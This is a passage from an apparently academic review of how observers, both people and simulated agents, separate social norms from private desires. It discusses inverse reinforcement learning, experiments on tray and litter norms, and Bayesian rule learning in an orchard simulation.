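An error in the estimate of altruism can't be offset elsewhere in the model. Suppose the observer slightly overestimates an agent's altruism. This adds a multiple of the partners' rewards to the agent's effective reward, and the observer has to cancel it to keep the predictions right. The value function can't cancel it, because it can shift only by a constant. Changing the agent's own intrinsic reward doesn't work either, because the change would have to be the same in both groups, and the partners differ between them. The remaining option is to shrink the partners' intrinsic rewards, but as Villin and Dimitrakakis point out in the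 proof, this would change the predictions about the partners' own behavior.

The argument seems to require that the agent's partners have preferences, a condition missing from the theorem. If they are indifferent between outcomes, caring about them has no effect on what the agent does, and no choice of groups will reveal its altruism.

The theorem applies to unlimited data, so Villin and Dimitrakakis also ran simulations. They gave the learner 200 recorded games from randomly generated environments with three players and 512 situations. The recordings came either all from one group or from the four groups possible with four agents. Their main method first estimates how the agents behave, then looks for rewards under which that behavior would be close to a Boltzmann response. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the method's error for altruism was 0.024 with four groups and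 0.352 with one. Its error for intrinsic rewards was about seven times smaller with four groups than with one.

Having several groups helped some methods more than others. A simpler method, which assumes that the agents are in an exact equilibrium of Boltzmann choices, had an altruism error of 0.040 with four groups and only 0.059 with one. The researchers had generated the behavior from such an equilibrium, so the method's assumption about how the agents plan was correct by construction, which is impossible to arrange for real people. With four players, the method became less reliable, and its results got worse as the amount of data grew.

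### What entangled estimates did in a kitchen

A second test used a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Two of three chefs worked each shift. One wanted to deliver meals, one wanted to cook them, and the third wanted both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so the learner never saw a helpful chef.

Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the inferred rewards to build an AI partner for one of the chefs. The partner maximized the intrinsic reward of the chef it replaced plus a multiple of the other chef's. They varied this multiple, the partner's level of altruism, from −8 to 8. When they inferred the rewards from all three pairs of chefs, the partner behaved almost exactly like one built from the true rewards at every level of altruism.

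For comparison, an existing method called MAMQL learned from one pair only. When the partner built from MAMQL's estimates was made more altruistic, the human-like chef did no better, and in some cases did worse. MAMQL's estimates of the altruism levels were not especially bad, with an error of 0.080, but its error for the intrinsic rewards was 0.330, compared with 0.016 for the method that used three pairs. The partner was apparently trying hard to give its teammate things the teammate didn't want, and the more weight it put on the teammate's supposed wishes, the more this mistake affected its behavior.

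Altruism differs from a norm because it is a concern for what particular other people want, so its effect on behavior depends on who is present. A norm may be the same in every group. Suppose the kitchen has a rule against standing in front of the pot, and any chef who breaks it loses C. This penalty depends only on the situation and the chef's own action, so the model can include it in each chef's intrinsic reward and fit every group's behavior equally well. The theorem would still hold, and the learner would represent the rule as something that all the chefs happen to want.

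The strategy of watching the same person while one cause changes and the other stays fixed carries over to norms only by analogy. For a norm, the groups would have to differ in their rules or in how strongly they hold them. The observer might also have to separate three causes instead of two, because a new group brings new people to care about as well as new rules. Villin and Dimitrakakis do not prove any results for that case.

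### The way a person plans

These results all assume that the observer knows how people turn wants into actions, usually by Boltzmann choice. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behavior, biases included. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward.

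A diner who always returns the tray may be a good planner who wants to return it. But the same behavior would come from a diner who hates returning trays and always picks the worst option, or from one who wants nothing and returns trays by reflex. Unlike the ambiguity in the theorem by Cao and colleagues, this one may remain even when the observer watches the diner in more environments, because a diner who always picks the worst option can do so in all of them.

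Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such alternatives, even if they seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. A short program can turn any description of the behavior into the reflex explanation. Another can flip the sign of both reward and planner, so the explanation that the diner hates trays and plans perversely is about as simple as the one that the diner likes them and plans well.

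They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the reflex one, because it must include many details about human biases. This part is a conjecture and open to doubt, because the shortest description of human behavior may itself refer to wants and plans. Even then, the reasonable explanation would only be about as simple as its rivals, which would still include the sign-flipped version.

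People can judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what roughly rational behavior looks like. They call these "normative assumptions", but the term doesn't refer to social norms such as tray rules.

The practical danger is mistaking a difference in planning for a difference in norms. Suppose an observer who assumes β = 1 in two canteens infers that diners value returning over leaving by 2 in the first and by 1 in the second. The second canteen may lack a norm worth 1, or its diners may be more distracted, with a β of 0.5. The earlier example is safer because diners preferred returning in one canteen and leaving in the other, and a change in β alone can't reverse a preference as long as β stays positive.

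### Sources of variation and their assumptions

Two recent economic models use variation between groups. *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (2026) divides utility into the intrinsic payoff a person gets from following a norm and a social payoff that depends on the fraction of others who comply. *When the Norm is Wrong* (2026), which studies the adoption of microfinance, relies on differences in what people's network neighbors do. It must assume that the neighbors' own characteristics, such as income, affect a household only through the neighbors' decisions to adopt. The assumption would fail if a rich neighbor lent the household money, so that it no longer needed microfinance.

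The table includes these and other kinds of variation that could separate a norm from a private reward.

| What varies | What the observer compares | What the observer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The same person where the norm holds and where it doesn't | Private reward and consistency of choice are the same in both, and the person knows which norm applies |
| Group | The same person among people who comply more or less, or who have different norms | Companions matter only through the norm, as in *When the Norm is Wrong*, and people didn't pick companions who share their tastes |
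| Monitoring | Behavior with and without a chance that others will notice and punish | Being watched changes only the expected sanction; any respect for the rule that remains still looks like private reward |
| Surveyed norms | Choices in several situations against what other people say is appropriate there | Answers describe the shared standard and not the respondents' own tastes, and appropriateness doesn't simply rise and fall with private reward |
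| Sanctions on others | How bystanders respond when somebody else does the act | Bystanders are enforcing a shared standard, not expressing personal annoyance |
| Restricted rule language | Explanations in which norms must take a certain form, such as "never enter a zone of this type" | The true norm fits that form, and no private taste has the same pattern |

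## How people infer norms and desires from watching others

An ideal observer could watch people for as long as it took to separate norms from desires, but ordinary observers draw conclusions after seeing one or two actions. Tan and Ong asked how ordinary observers believe norms affect behavior, and whether their conclusions follow from those beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### Three theories of what a norm does

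The models contain an actor, who can follow or break a possible norm, and a judge, who sees any violation and can object or stay silent. Each has a desire. The judge's desire matters because someone who asks a diner to return a tray may want the table rather than be enforcing a norm.

Tan and Ong drew three causal graphs, each a possible lay theory of norms. In the fully connected graph, norms shape desires, and both affect actions. A diner who grew up with a tray rule may therefore like returning trays and also feel bound to do it. In the joint-effect graph, norms and desires both affect actions, but norms don't affect desires. The worked tray example made the same assumption. In the desire-mediation graph, norms affect actions only by changing desires. The joint-effect graph roughly matches Kant's distinction between desire and duty, and the desire-mediation graph matches Hume's view that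 only desires move people to act. Tan and Ong also included two simpler models, one with only desires and one with only norms.

### Trays and litter

In the experiment, 200 American participants each read two illustrated stories online. In the first, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey has been watching without Bailey's knowledge, and can either ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the second, Avery walks down a city street with some crumpled paper and tosses it on the ground. Darcy sees this and can ask Avery to pick it up.

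For each story, Tan and Ong randomly gave each participant one of five sets of questions:

- how likely the norm and the desires are before anyone acts, and how likely the desires are with and without the norm
- how likely each action is, given only the person's desire
- how likely each action is, given only the norm
- how likely each action is, given both
- how likely the norm and the desires are after seeing what the actor and the judge do

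The first four sets supplied the probabilities that the models needed. The models then predicted the answers to the fifth.

The direct judgments counted against both simpler graphs. Participants thought that people's desires depended on whether there was a norm, which the joint-effect graph rules out. They also thought that a norm changed what people would do even when their desires stayed the same, which desire mediation rules out. Both results held in both stories, so only the fully connected graph was consistent with the judgments.

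The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with participants' final conclusions, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

| Model | Tray story | Littering story |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In the littering story, the fully connected graph did best, as the direct judgments would suggest. On this graph, littering is evidence against a norm because a norm would have both restrained Avery directly and made Avery less likely to want to litter. Desire mediation includes only the second effect, and it gave the norm too high a probability after a violation.

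In the tray story the ranking was reversed, with the two graphs that the direct judgments had ruled out predicting the conclusions better than the remaining graph. A model with no role for norms did as well as the fully connected graph. Tan and Ong suspect that participants differed too much from one another, perhaps even in which graph they had in mind.

A made-up example shows how such differences could make a model with the right graph predict poorly. Suppose everyone agrees that an abandoned tray is nine times as likely without a norm as with one. After seeing the tray, a participant who gave the norm a probability of 0.5 should drop to 0.10, while one who began at 0.98 should drop only to 0.84. Their average conclusion is 0.47, but applying Bayes' rule to their average starting belief of 0.74 gives 0.24. A model with the right graph would therefore miss their average if its inputs were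 averages, even though both participants reason perfectly. A wrong graph that predicts a smaller drop could come closer by luck. This doesn't explain why the littering story came out differently, though.

The correlations are also a crude test, because they cover only eight kinds of conclusion per story and a model whose estimates were all 0.2 too high would still have a correlation of 1. The direct judgments seem to be better evidence for the fully connected graph than its slightly higher average correlation (0.939, compared with 0.931 for the joint-effect graph).

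### When somebody objects

In both stories, the violation lowered participants' belief in the norm, and an objection from the judge raised it again. A Bayesian observer would respond the same way, because people are more likely to object to a violation if there is a norm.

With the numbers from the worked tray example, one abandoned tray lowers the probability of a norm from 0.5 to 0.19. Suppose a bystander, Casey, objects with probability 0.4 if there is a norm and 0.05 if there isn't. An objection raises the probability to 0.65, above the original 0.5, while silence lowers it to 0.13. An observer who treated the norm as a fact about Bailey alone could not use Casey's reaction this way.

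Casey might also have objected out of a personal wish to see the tray returned, and participants did raise their estimate of that wish. The problem is more serious when the person who objects has power. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, found that people who watch a punishment draw conclusions about the act and the authority's motives together. The preprint reports 1,254 participants across three experiments. An observer who already suspects a manager of bullying has another explanation for a reprimand, and so learns less about the rule. Observers can therefore reasonably disagree about what the same punishment means, and for some of them it undermines the authority's legitimacy instead of teaching the norm.

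### What else could they have done?

Tan and Ong gave each character two options, but an observer in ordinary life also has to think of the alternatives. Chen and colleagues used language models for this step in their six experiments on relationships, with 1,554 participants. One component proposes alternatives to the action in a story, such as fetching a knife to cut a burrito instead of biting from the same end. Another scores each option for how well it satisfies the pair's desire, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes the two people to each other. The inverse-planning model uses these scores as inputs.

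The model's penalty for discomfort takes this form:

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here risk is the exposure the action involves, I is the pair's intimacy on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy removes the discomfort. Chen and colleagues report that the model captures people's inferences about desires, surroundings and relationships. The finding supports the idea that people weigh desires against social penalties, but the penalty in this model depends on the particular pair, whereas a tray norm applies to everyone in the canteen.

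### Who has to follow the rule

A visitor who is sure there is a tray rule may still not know whom it covers, since it might apply only to staff. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied how people decide whether a norm is parochial, applying only to some groups, or inclusive, applying to everybody.

The 480 adults in the main study saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, each with the label "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether the rule also applied to other islanders with ribbons and to a visitor from a third group. They then repeated the task with hats.

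The researchers varied the size of the group that the four offenders came from. If the rule applied to everyone, four offenders from the same group would be unsurprising when that group made up 80% of the island, but a suspicious coincidence when it made up 20%. A learner who automatically assumes that each group has its own rules should ignore group size, because the groups behave alike in every condition.

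The model quantifies the coincidence using the size principle. If a hypothesis covers a fraction f of the ribbon-wearers, the probability of drawing n particular offenders at random is proportional to (1/f)^n. When four offenders all come from a group that makes up 20% of the ribbon-wearers, the evidence favors the parochial rule by 5^4, or 625 to 1. If the group makes up 80%, the ratio is only 1.25^4, or about 2.4 to 1.

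| Offenders' group as share of island | Applied rule to the offenders' group | Applied rule to the other group | Applied rule to the visitor | Model's probability of an inclusive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 28% | 42% | Below 1% |
| 50% | 87% | 39% | 48% | 6% |
| 80% | 92% | 48% | 53% | 29% |
| 100% | 83% | 71% | 72% | 50% |

Participants responded to group size, but they were far more inclusive than the model, which began with no preference between the two kinds of rule. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias toward inclusive rules.

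That can't be the whole explanation if everyone has the same bias, because each row requires different prior odds. The 28% in the first row requires odds of about 240 to 1 in favor of an inclusive rule, the second row about 10 to 1, and the third a little over 2 to 1. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, an earlier report on the same experiment, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) tried prior odds up to 200 to 1. A mixture of people with different priors might fit the results. Alternatively, many participants may not have treated the four offenders as a random sample, which the size principle requires. Someone who thinks the experimenter chose the examples to make a point has no reason to be surprised that they match. The study shows that people use group size in the right direction, but much less than this model predicts.

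A second study gave 120 children the 20% and 80% versions. Like adults, children aged seven and eight were more likely to infer a parochial rule from the small group. Those aged five and six made mostly inclusive judgments in both versions. Partington and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which children readily extended norms from one person to others but treated preferences as personal. The visitor in the canteen needs to make the same distinction, and children seem to make it before they can work out a norm's limits from statistics.

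### Individuals within a group

A group's members may share a norm but give it different weight. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, represent this with a hierarchy. Each person has a set of weights for how much they value themselves, their relatives, their own group, people in general, and people with whom they have direct or indirect relations of give and take. The model draws each person's weights from a bell curve for their group:

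W_i ~ Normal(W_norm, Σ)

W_norm is the average of the group members' weights and serves as the group's norm. Σ sets how much the weights vary between members. The learner infers both the average and the individual weights from people's choices.

Suppose a learner knows that a group's average weight on relatives is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. One member's few choices suggest a weight of 0.7, with an uncertainty of 0.2. The best estimate for that member is about 0.46, closer to the group average because the group's standard deviation is smaller than the uncertainty from the member's choices. (This ignores the model's requirement that the weights be positive and add up to one.) With more observations of that person, the estimate would move toward the weight their own choices suggest.

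Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in simulations, not with human participants. Their learner watched a society of 20 agents but mostly saw its relatives and group. It quickly inferred their values but remained unsure about the other group's. The hierarchy explains how a newcomer could learn about people they have barely met. However, because it defines the norm as an average, it would count a shared fondness for relatives as a norm.

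### Norms as ways of acting together

In two other accounts, a norm solves a problem that people face jointly. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, add a shared bias to each person's private reward:

R_i(s) = R_individual,i(s) + R_norm(s)

The bias favors situations with certain features, such as being on the right side of a road. Each agent infers this bias from the group's past behavior using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and expects the others to follow it too.

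In their hallway game, two players started at opposite ends of a small grid, each on the other's goal. They earned a bonus only if they reached their own goals at the same moment, and they collided if they both stayed in the middle row. Suppose one player goes through the middle and the other along the top. If the first player only predicts the partner's next move and expects the top again, the middle and the bottom are equally safe replies. By the same reasoning, the partner sees the top and the bottom as equally safe. If both choose at random, they will both pick the bottom a quarter of the time and collide. Players who instead ask what rule they have been following as a pair will repeat it.

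The analysis covered 23 pairs, who succeeded in 17.5 of 20 rounds on average and changed rows in 14% of rounds. This switching rate was close to that of the norm-learning model and far below that of the model that only predicts the partner. However, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that players who repeat their last choice whenever two options look equally good might behave the same way. The results of a second experiment with 45 pairs are harder to explain by repetition, because the layout changed halfway through. Players tended to carry over a rule about where to walk relative to the goals and entrances, not relative to their partner.

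Yu and Thompson (2024), in *People balance joint reward, fairness and complexity to develop social norms*, studied a game in which the players' interests conflict. Pairs chose parking spots 12 times without communicating. Both got a discount if they parked in the same color zone, and both paid a high price if they chose the same spot. The model scores a joint plan τ as

U(τ) = w_j × joint reward + w_f × fairness − w_c × complexity

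and applies Boltzmann choice to the scores. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the plan, so keeping the same spots is simpler than taking turns. The table gives the discounted prices and what the 144 pairs tended to do.

| Version | Orange spots | Purple spots | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 10 | 8 and 13 | Nearly all settled on one orange spot each |
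| 2 | 10 and 10 | 1 and 13 | Orange was still the most common choice, but more pairs settled on nothing |
| 3 | 10 and 10 | 8 and 1 | Far more pairs settled on one purple spot each |

Taking turns on purple in the second version would have cost each player 7 on average instead of 10, but few pairs managed it. The full model fitted the mix of outcomes much better than models with only rewards or only complexity. Its error was 0.14, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.63 for the rewards-only model and 0.57 for the complexity-only model.

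Yu and Thompson take the rise of the unequal purple arrangement in the third version as a sign that people tolerate a smaller unfairness more readily. But self-interest could explain some of the rise more simply. In the third version, the worse-off player pays 8, less than the 10 for an orange spot, so both players gain by choosing purple. In the second version, the worse-off player pays 13 and would be better off on orange.

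These norms differ from the constraint in Tan and Ong's stories, which can hold a person back from something they want. A joint plan exists because it serves what the players want, and changing the prices changes the norm. An observer who sees two drivers take turns can therefore conclude that both value the better spot, but may learn very little about a diner's wishes from seeing the diner obey a tray rule. The games also don't show that players thought anyone ought to follow the pattern. Yu and Thompson counted a norm as present once a pair's choices fitted it twice in a row, so some of their norms may just be convenient habits.

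Ho and colleagues assumed that both players share the same goal, and Yu and Thompson displayed the prices, so neither game required players to discover a private reward. Success in these games shows that people can settle on a shared pattern, but not that they can distinguish what a partner wants from a rule the partner is following.

### Consistent reasoning and correct answers

The tray and littering stories give good evidence that people's conclusions roughly fit their own assumptions about norms and desires. The stories can't show whether those conclusions are true, because Bailey is fictional and has no real desires to check. A participant who believes that everyone hates returning trays could reason correctly from that belief and still be wrong about people in a real canteen who like doing it.

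This is more of a concern because the settings were familiar. Tan and Ong note that many participants were already certain of the norms before anyone acted. Participants also didn't have to come up with the norm themselves, because the questions stated it and they only had to judge how likely it was. A traveler abroad has neither advantage, and Tan and Ong recommend testing people in a less familiar setting.

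The island study compares people with an outside standard, an unbiased model, but departing from that model is a mistake only if its prior is right. The neutral prior was chosen for convenience and doesn't estimate how often real rules are inclusive. Partington and colleagues observe that most rules throughout history have applied to only some people, which suggests that an inclusive bias may often mislead people. The bias could still be sensible for a newcomer, since following a rule that doesn't apply often has milder consequences than breaking one that does.

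To measure observers' accuracy, researchers would need to know what caused the behavior. They could pay some players extra for parking in one spot, forbid others to park there, and ask observers to infer from the players' choices who wanted what and who was under the rule. Accuracy is easier to check with simulated agents, because the programmer sets both their desires and their norms. Tan later took this approach with agents who learn a whole system of rules from one another.

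## Bayesian learning of a shared rule system

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used simulated agents to study how a newcomer could learn a group's whole system of rules by watching. The basic method comes from earlier work that tested candidate rules one at a time.

### Norms on a graph

In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues represented behavior as movement between points in a network. A norm can forbid or require visiting a point, and it may apply only after the traveler has passed another point. The observer knows the traveler's destination and every route to it. For each candidate norm, the observer calculates how much better it explains the chosen route than the hypothesis that there are no norms.

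Suppose a traveler can get from a to d through either b or c, and picks at random if no norm applies. If there is a norm, the traveler obeys it with probability 0.99 and otherwise picks at random from both routes. A ban on b then raises the chance of going through c from 0.5 to 0.995, so each trip through c roughly doubles the odds of the ban, while each trip through b divides them by 100. A duty to visit c would fit the same trips equally well, and both norms could be in force. Cranefield and colleagues therefore compare each norm with the absence of norms rather than with other norms.

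Punishment is a second source of evidence. In the experiments, other agents noticed 99% of violations and punished 99% of those they noticed, while punishments unrelated to any norm had a 1% chance of occurring. One punishment just after an apparent violation of a norm therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98.

The main test used a network of 35 points with seven norms. After the learner observed one trip, 63% of its plans complied with the norms, but it considered only 43% of the plans that the norms allowed. After 20 trips, these figures were 65% and 96%. The additional trips mostly helped the learner identify permitted routes, and about a third of its plans still broke norms. Two earlier methods did much worse because they inferred so many restrictions that they ruled out nearly every permitted plan.

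### Beliefs and costs in a Markov game

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call their framework a norm-augmented Markov game. It is a Markov game in which each agent also has beliefs about which rules are in force. A rule is the yes/no function v described earlier. The agent starts with a prior for each rule:

P(v) = probability that the whole group complies with v at a rate of at least 1 − ε

Here ε is the tolerated rate of rule violations. With four agents, 300 steps and an ε of 0.05, for example, 60 violations of a rule would be tolerated. The agent multiplies the priors of individual rules to get the prior for a set of rules, which treats the rules as independent.

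This definition depends only on what agents do, not on what they approve of, so it is closer to a descriptive norm than to the injunctive norms that Tan and Ong studied. A habit that nearly everyone happened to share would satisfy it. The normative element comes from the violation cost C, which can also differ between rules. Agent i's augmented reward extends the earlier penalty formula to many uncertain rules:

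R′_i = R_i − Σ P_i(v) × C_i(v) × v(h)

where h is the agent's history and the sum runs over all candidate rules.

Weighing every possible set of rules would take too long, so the simulated agents use one of two shortcuts. With thresholding, an agent obeys a rule once its probability reaches 0.95 and ignores it below that. With sampling, an agent picks a set of rules at random according to its beliefs, follows them for a number of steps, and then picks again. A sampling agent therefore sometimes follows rules it considers unlikely.

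The agents also have two planning modes. Normally, an agent collects apples and takes into account the penalty for breaking prohibitions. When an obligation comes into force, the agent ignores apples and gets a reward of 1 for fulfilling the obligation, minus penalties for moving and for breaking prohibitions on the way. If it has several obligations, it fulfills them in the order in which they arose.

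Private reward is therefore weighed against prohibitions but not against active obligations. A farmer who owes somebody a payment will walk past any number of apples to deliver it. In the augmented reward formula, by contrast, a large enough private gain could outweigh either kind of rule.

### From an action to a belief

To learn rules, an agent runs the same planner on behalf of the others. It works out how valuable each action would be to them if a given rule were in force, and assumes that they follow Boltzmann choice. It then updates its belief in that rule:

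new P(v) ∝ P(observed actions | v is the only rule) × old P(v)

In the appendix, an apple is worth 1, an action carries a penalty of 0.01, breaking a prohibition carries a penalty of 1, and each rule has a prior of 0.05. If later events are left out, an agent that must step onto either a square with an apple or an empty square takes the apple with probability 0.73 when no rule protects it. When a rule does, the penalty for breaking it cancels the apple's value, and the probability drops to 0.5.

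Each time an agent leaves the apple, the odds on the rule therefore grow by a factor of 0.50 / 0.27, or about 1.9. To get from the prior of 0.05 to the threshold of 0.95, the odds must grow by a factor of 361, which takes ten such choices in a row. A theft multiplies the odds by only 0.68, because this likelihood allows for frequent violations even when the rule exists.

The learner considers 68 candidate rules, which can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets. It updates each rule separately, so it tracks only 68 probabilities, but somebody still has to write the list of rules. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) removes that requirement by searching through the rules that a grammar can generate, and tests the method on a simulated robot that handles objects.

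### What the assumption of shared rules saves

The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the rules and follows them. Without this assumption, it would have to estimate what each of them believes. In a group of four with 68 candidate rules, that would add 204 probabilities, one per rule for each of the three other agents, not counting what those agents believe about one another. The language-model newcomer in *Reading the Room* (2026) does infer each agent's belief about the norm.

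The assumption also lets the learner pool evidence across agents. If three agents each leave three or four apples alone, their combined choices can be enough to infer a rule, even if no single agent's choices would be. When a rule applies only to some people, the learner needs candidate rules that include that condition, such as "if you look like a cleaner, clean the river."

The assumption is false when the others are learning too. If a novice takes an apple out of ignorance, the act counts as evidence against the rule, just as it would if the novice had known the rule. This does little harm while most of the group is experienced, but it becomes important when the experienced members start to die.

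### Five rules in an orchard

The experiments take place in an orchard with a river. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby and more slowly when the river is dirty. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", but territory and appearance have an effect only through the rules.

Three experienced agents, one of each type, were certain of five rules. Two were prohibitions, against stripping sparse patches of apples and against taking apples from someone else's territory. The other three were obligations, including that the cleaner clean the river and that the farmer pay the cleaner in apples. A fourth agent watched them for 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times.

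They measured precision, the share of accepted rules that were in force, and recall, the share of rules in force that the learner accepted. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates from these averages.

| Steps | Precision | Recall | Real rules accepted | False rules accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
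| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The learner found most of the real rules within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn from punishment without a model of the environment need millions. But this learner started with a model of how the orchard works and a list of candidate rules that included the real ones.

The learner's main weakness is that it accepts false rules, and more observation made this worse. With one real rule in force, it accepted about nine false ones, and with two, three or four real rules it accepted about 11 or 12. The false rules therefore seem to come mainly from the environment and the list of candidates, not from the number of rules the agents follow.

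Groups with the five rules collected more apples in total, and few of their fields dried out. Without the rules, the fields dried out quickly. The cleaning duties seem to have helped most, while the ban on stripping sparse patches had little effect. Three of the four agents knew the rules from the start, so this comparison is mainly evidence about the value of the rules rather than of learning them.

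### Why the learner accepted too many rules

Some false rules described situations that the agents avoided by accident. For example, the learner inferred that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. The agents had no such rule, but they cleaned the river so regularly that it didn't get that dirty.

This conclusion is odd for a Bayesian learner, because a situation that never arises provides no direct evidence about how people behave in it. The rule should have stayed at its prior of 0.05. One possible explanation is that the planner looks ahead. An agent who would have to stand still beside a filthy river has more reason to clean it early, so the learner may have counted ordinary cleaning as evidence for the ban. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan diagnosed the problem by inspecting individual runs and did not isolate the mechanism.

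Oren and Meneguzzi had found similar errors in a method they first presented in 2013, which infers prohibitions from the states that agents avoid. Their paper, *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), treats the errors as harmless in practice because agents who comply with the norms never reach those states. But the errors are harmless only while conditions stay the same. If the cleaner left and the river filled with dirt, a newcomer who believed in the ban would stand still when somebody needed to clean. Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues reviewed 35 studies in *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (2026) and similarly warned that rare behavior isn't necessarily forbidden, since many possible actions are irrelevant.

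Other false rules followed from real ones. The list included a duty for cleaners to act when dirt exceeds 30%, and six versions of the same duty with thresholds from 35% to 60%. Anyone who obeys the first also obeys the other six. If the learner accepts all seven, six count as errors, even though they would never make it misbehave. The errors are therefore less harmful in practice than the precision of 0.32 suggests. Cranefield and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the learner's plans instead of its list of norms.

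Separate updating makes the overlap worse because it prevents explaining away. Take two rules that both require a cleaner to act when the river is 45% dirty, each with a prior of 0.05. Suppose the observed cleaning is 361 times as likely when at least one rule is in force as when neither is. Separate updating raises each rule's probability to 0.95, so the learner accepts both. A learner that considered them together would give each rule a probability of 0.50, and only 0.025 to both being in force. If it then learned that one rule was in force, the other's probability would fall back to 0.05.

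Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest first updating the rules individually and then combining the results into beliefs about sets of rules.

### The payment nobody recognized

The learner had the opposite problem with the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Its average belief in this rule was only about 0.4 after 300 steps. To pay, the farmer had to catch a moving cleaner, and often failed. The learner tended to infer that there was no duty rather than that it was hard to fulfill.

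A better learner would have treated the chase as evidence. The planner can do this in principle, but it discounts future rewards by 10% per step. If the cleaner is ten steps away, moving one step closer raises the discounted value of paying by only about 0.04, so the duty makes that step only about 4% more likely relative to standing still. In the earlier example, leaving a protected apple nearly doubled the odds. The learner may therefore have failed to distinguish a long chase from wandering.

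### Passing rules on

The next experiment tested whether rules could persist after the agents who knew them were gone. Six agents lived in the orchard, two of each type, and three of them knew the five rules at the start. Whenever an agent reached the end of its lifespan, a newcomer of the same type replaced it, starting with a prior of 0.05 for every rule. Each run lasted nine lifespans.

The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps, although the lone newcomer in the first experiment had learned most of them in 300 steps. By the end, the group had forgotten all of its original obligations.

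One reason is that fewer agents demonstrated them. All five companions could show a newcomer that apples were off-limits, but a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Another is that these agents sampled a new set of rules every ten steps. If an agent is 80% sure of a duty that takes 25 steps, it has to sample that duty three times in a row to finish, which happens only about half the time. Otherwise it abandons the task and goes back to collecting apples.

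The assumption that everyone knows the rules probably made this worse. When an agent abandons a duty, an observer who assumes this will take it as evidence that the duty doesn't exist, though the agent may just have been unsure whether it did. The observer then believes in the duty less and abandons it more often, which gives the next newcomer even less to learn from.

People can also lose complicated norms as they pass them on, but unlike these agents, they can limit this loss by talking to each other. Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, taught 1,348 participants procedures for sharing parking spots with a partner. One procedure was to take the two cheapest spots of the same color and alternate who got the cheaper one. Partners who had learned different procedures and couldn't discuss them often simplified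 or lost them. The simplified versions gave one person the better spot every time. Pairs who could talk halfway through the game preserved the complex procedures well, even if they had started with different ones.

### Rules from nowhere

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also put three learners together with no existing rules to discover. Each learner gave each of the 68 candidate rules a prior probability of only 0.05, but an agent that samples from this prior still tries out 3.4 rules at a time on average. If it tries a rule against moving while facing east, it stands still whenever it faces east. The others take this as evidence for the rule and become more likely to try it themselves. Eventually, all three may become sure of a rule that none of them believed at the start.

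The agents did converge on shared rules in this way, without any punishment. One of the most common was useful: egalitarians should clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. It emerged in 8 of the 13 runs, but so did the ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty. The ban on moving while facing east emerged in 6. (The appendix prints these shares as 0.61% and 0.46%, but with 13 runs they must be proportions, not percentages.)

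The agents dislike breaking any rule they believe in. If this dislike is strong enough, a firmly believed rule is stable whether or not it helps anyone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect rules to be more useful when agents choose strategically which ones to follow. Human groups may also create norms without intending to. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) reports five studies with 3,688 participants, which support the idea that weak biases in how people teach and draw inferences can produce norms as information passes from person to person.

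Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, tried to keep useless rules out of a model for hospitals. Their agents infer rules from what others do, test them in practice, and change their beliefs more gradually. The agents learned two clinical protocols from a list that also contained 30 control norms, and did not become confident in any invalid norms.

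Testing whether a rule works makes sense for medical protocols, which are supposed to help patients. Elsewhere, the test could mislead a newcomer, because groups sometimes enforce rules that do no good. A newcomer who dismissed every rule without an obvious benefit would break some that the group enforces.

### The learner already knows what others want

In the framework, both shared norms and private rewards influence what an agent does, but the learner infers only the norms from behavior. According to the appendix, every agent gets the same reward of 1 for an apple and the same penalty for an action, and the learner uses these known values to predict what the others will do.

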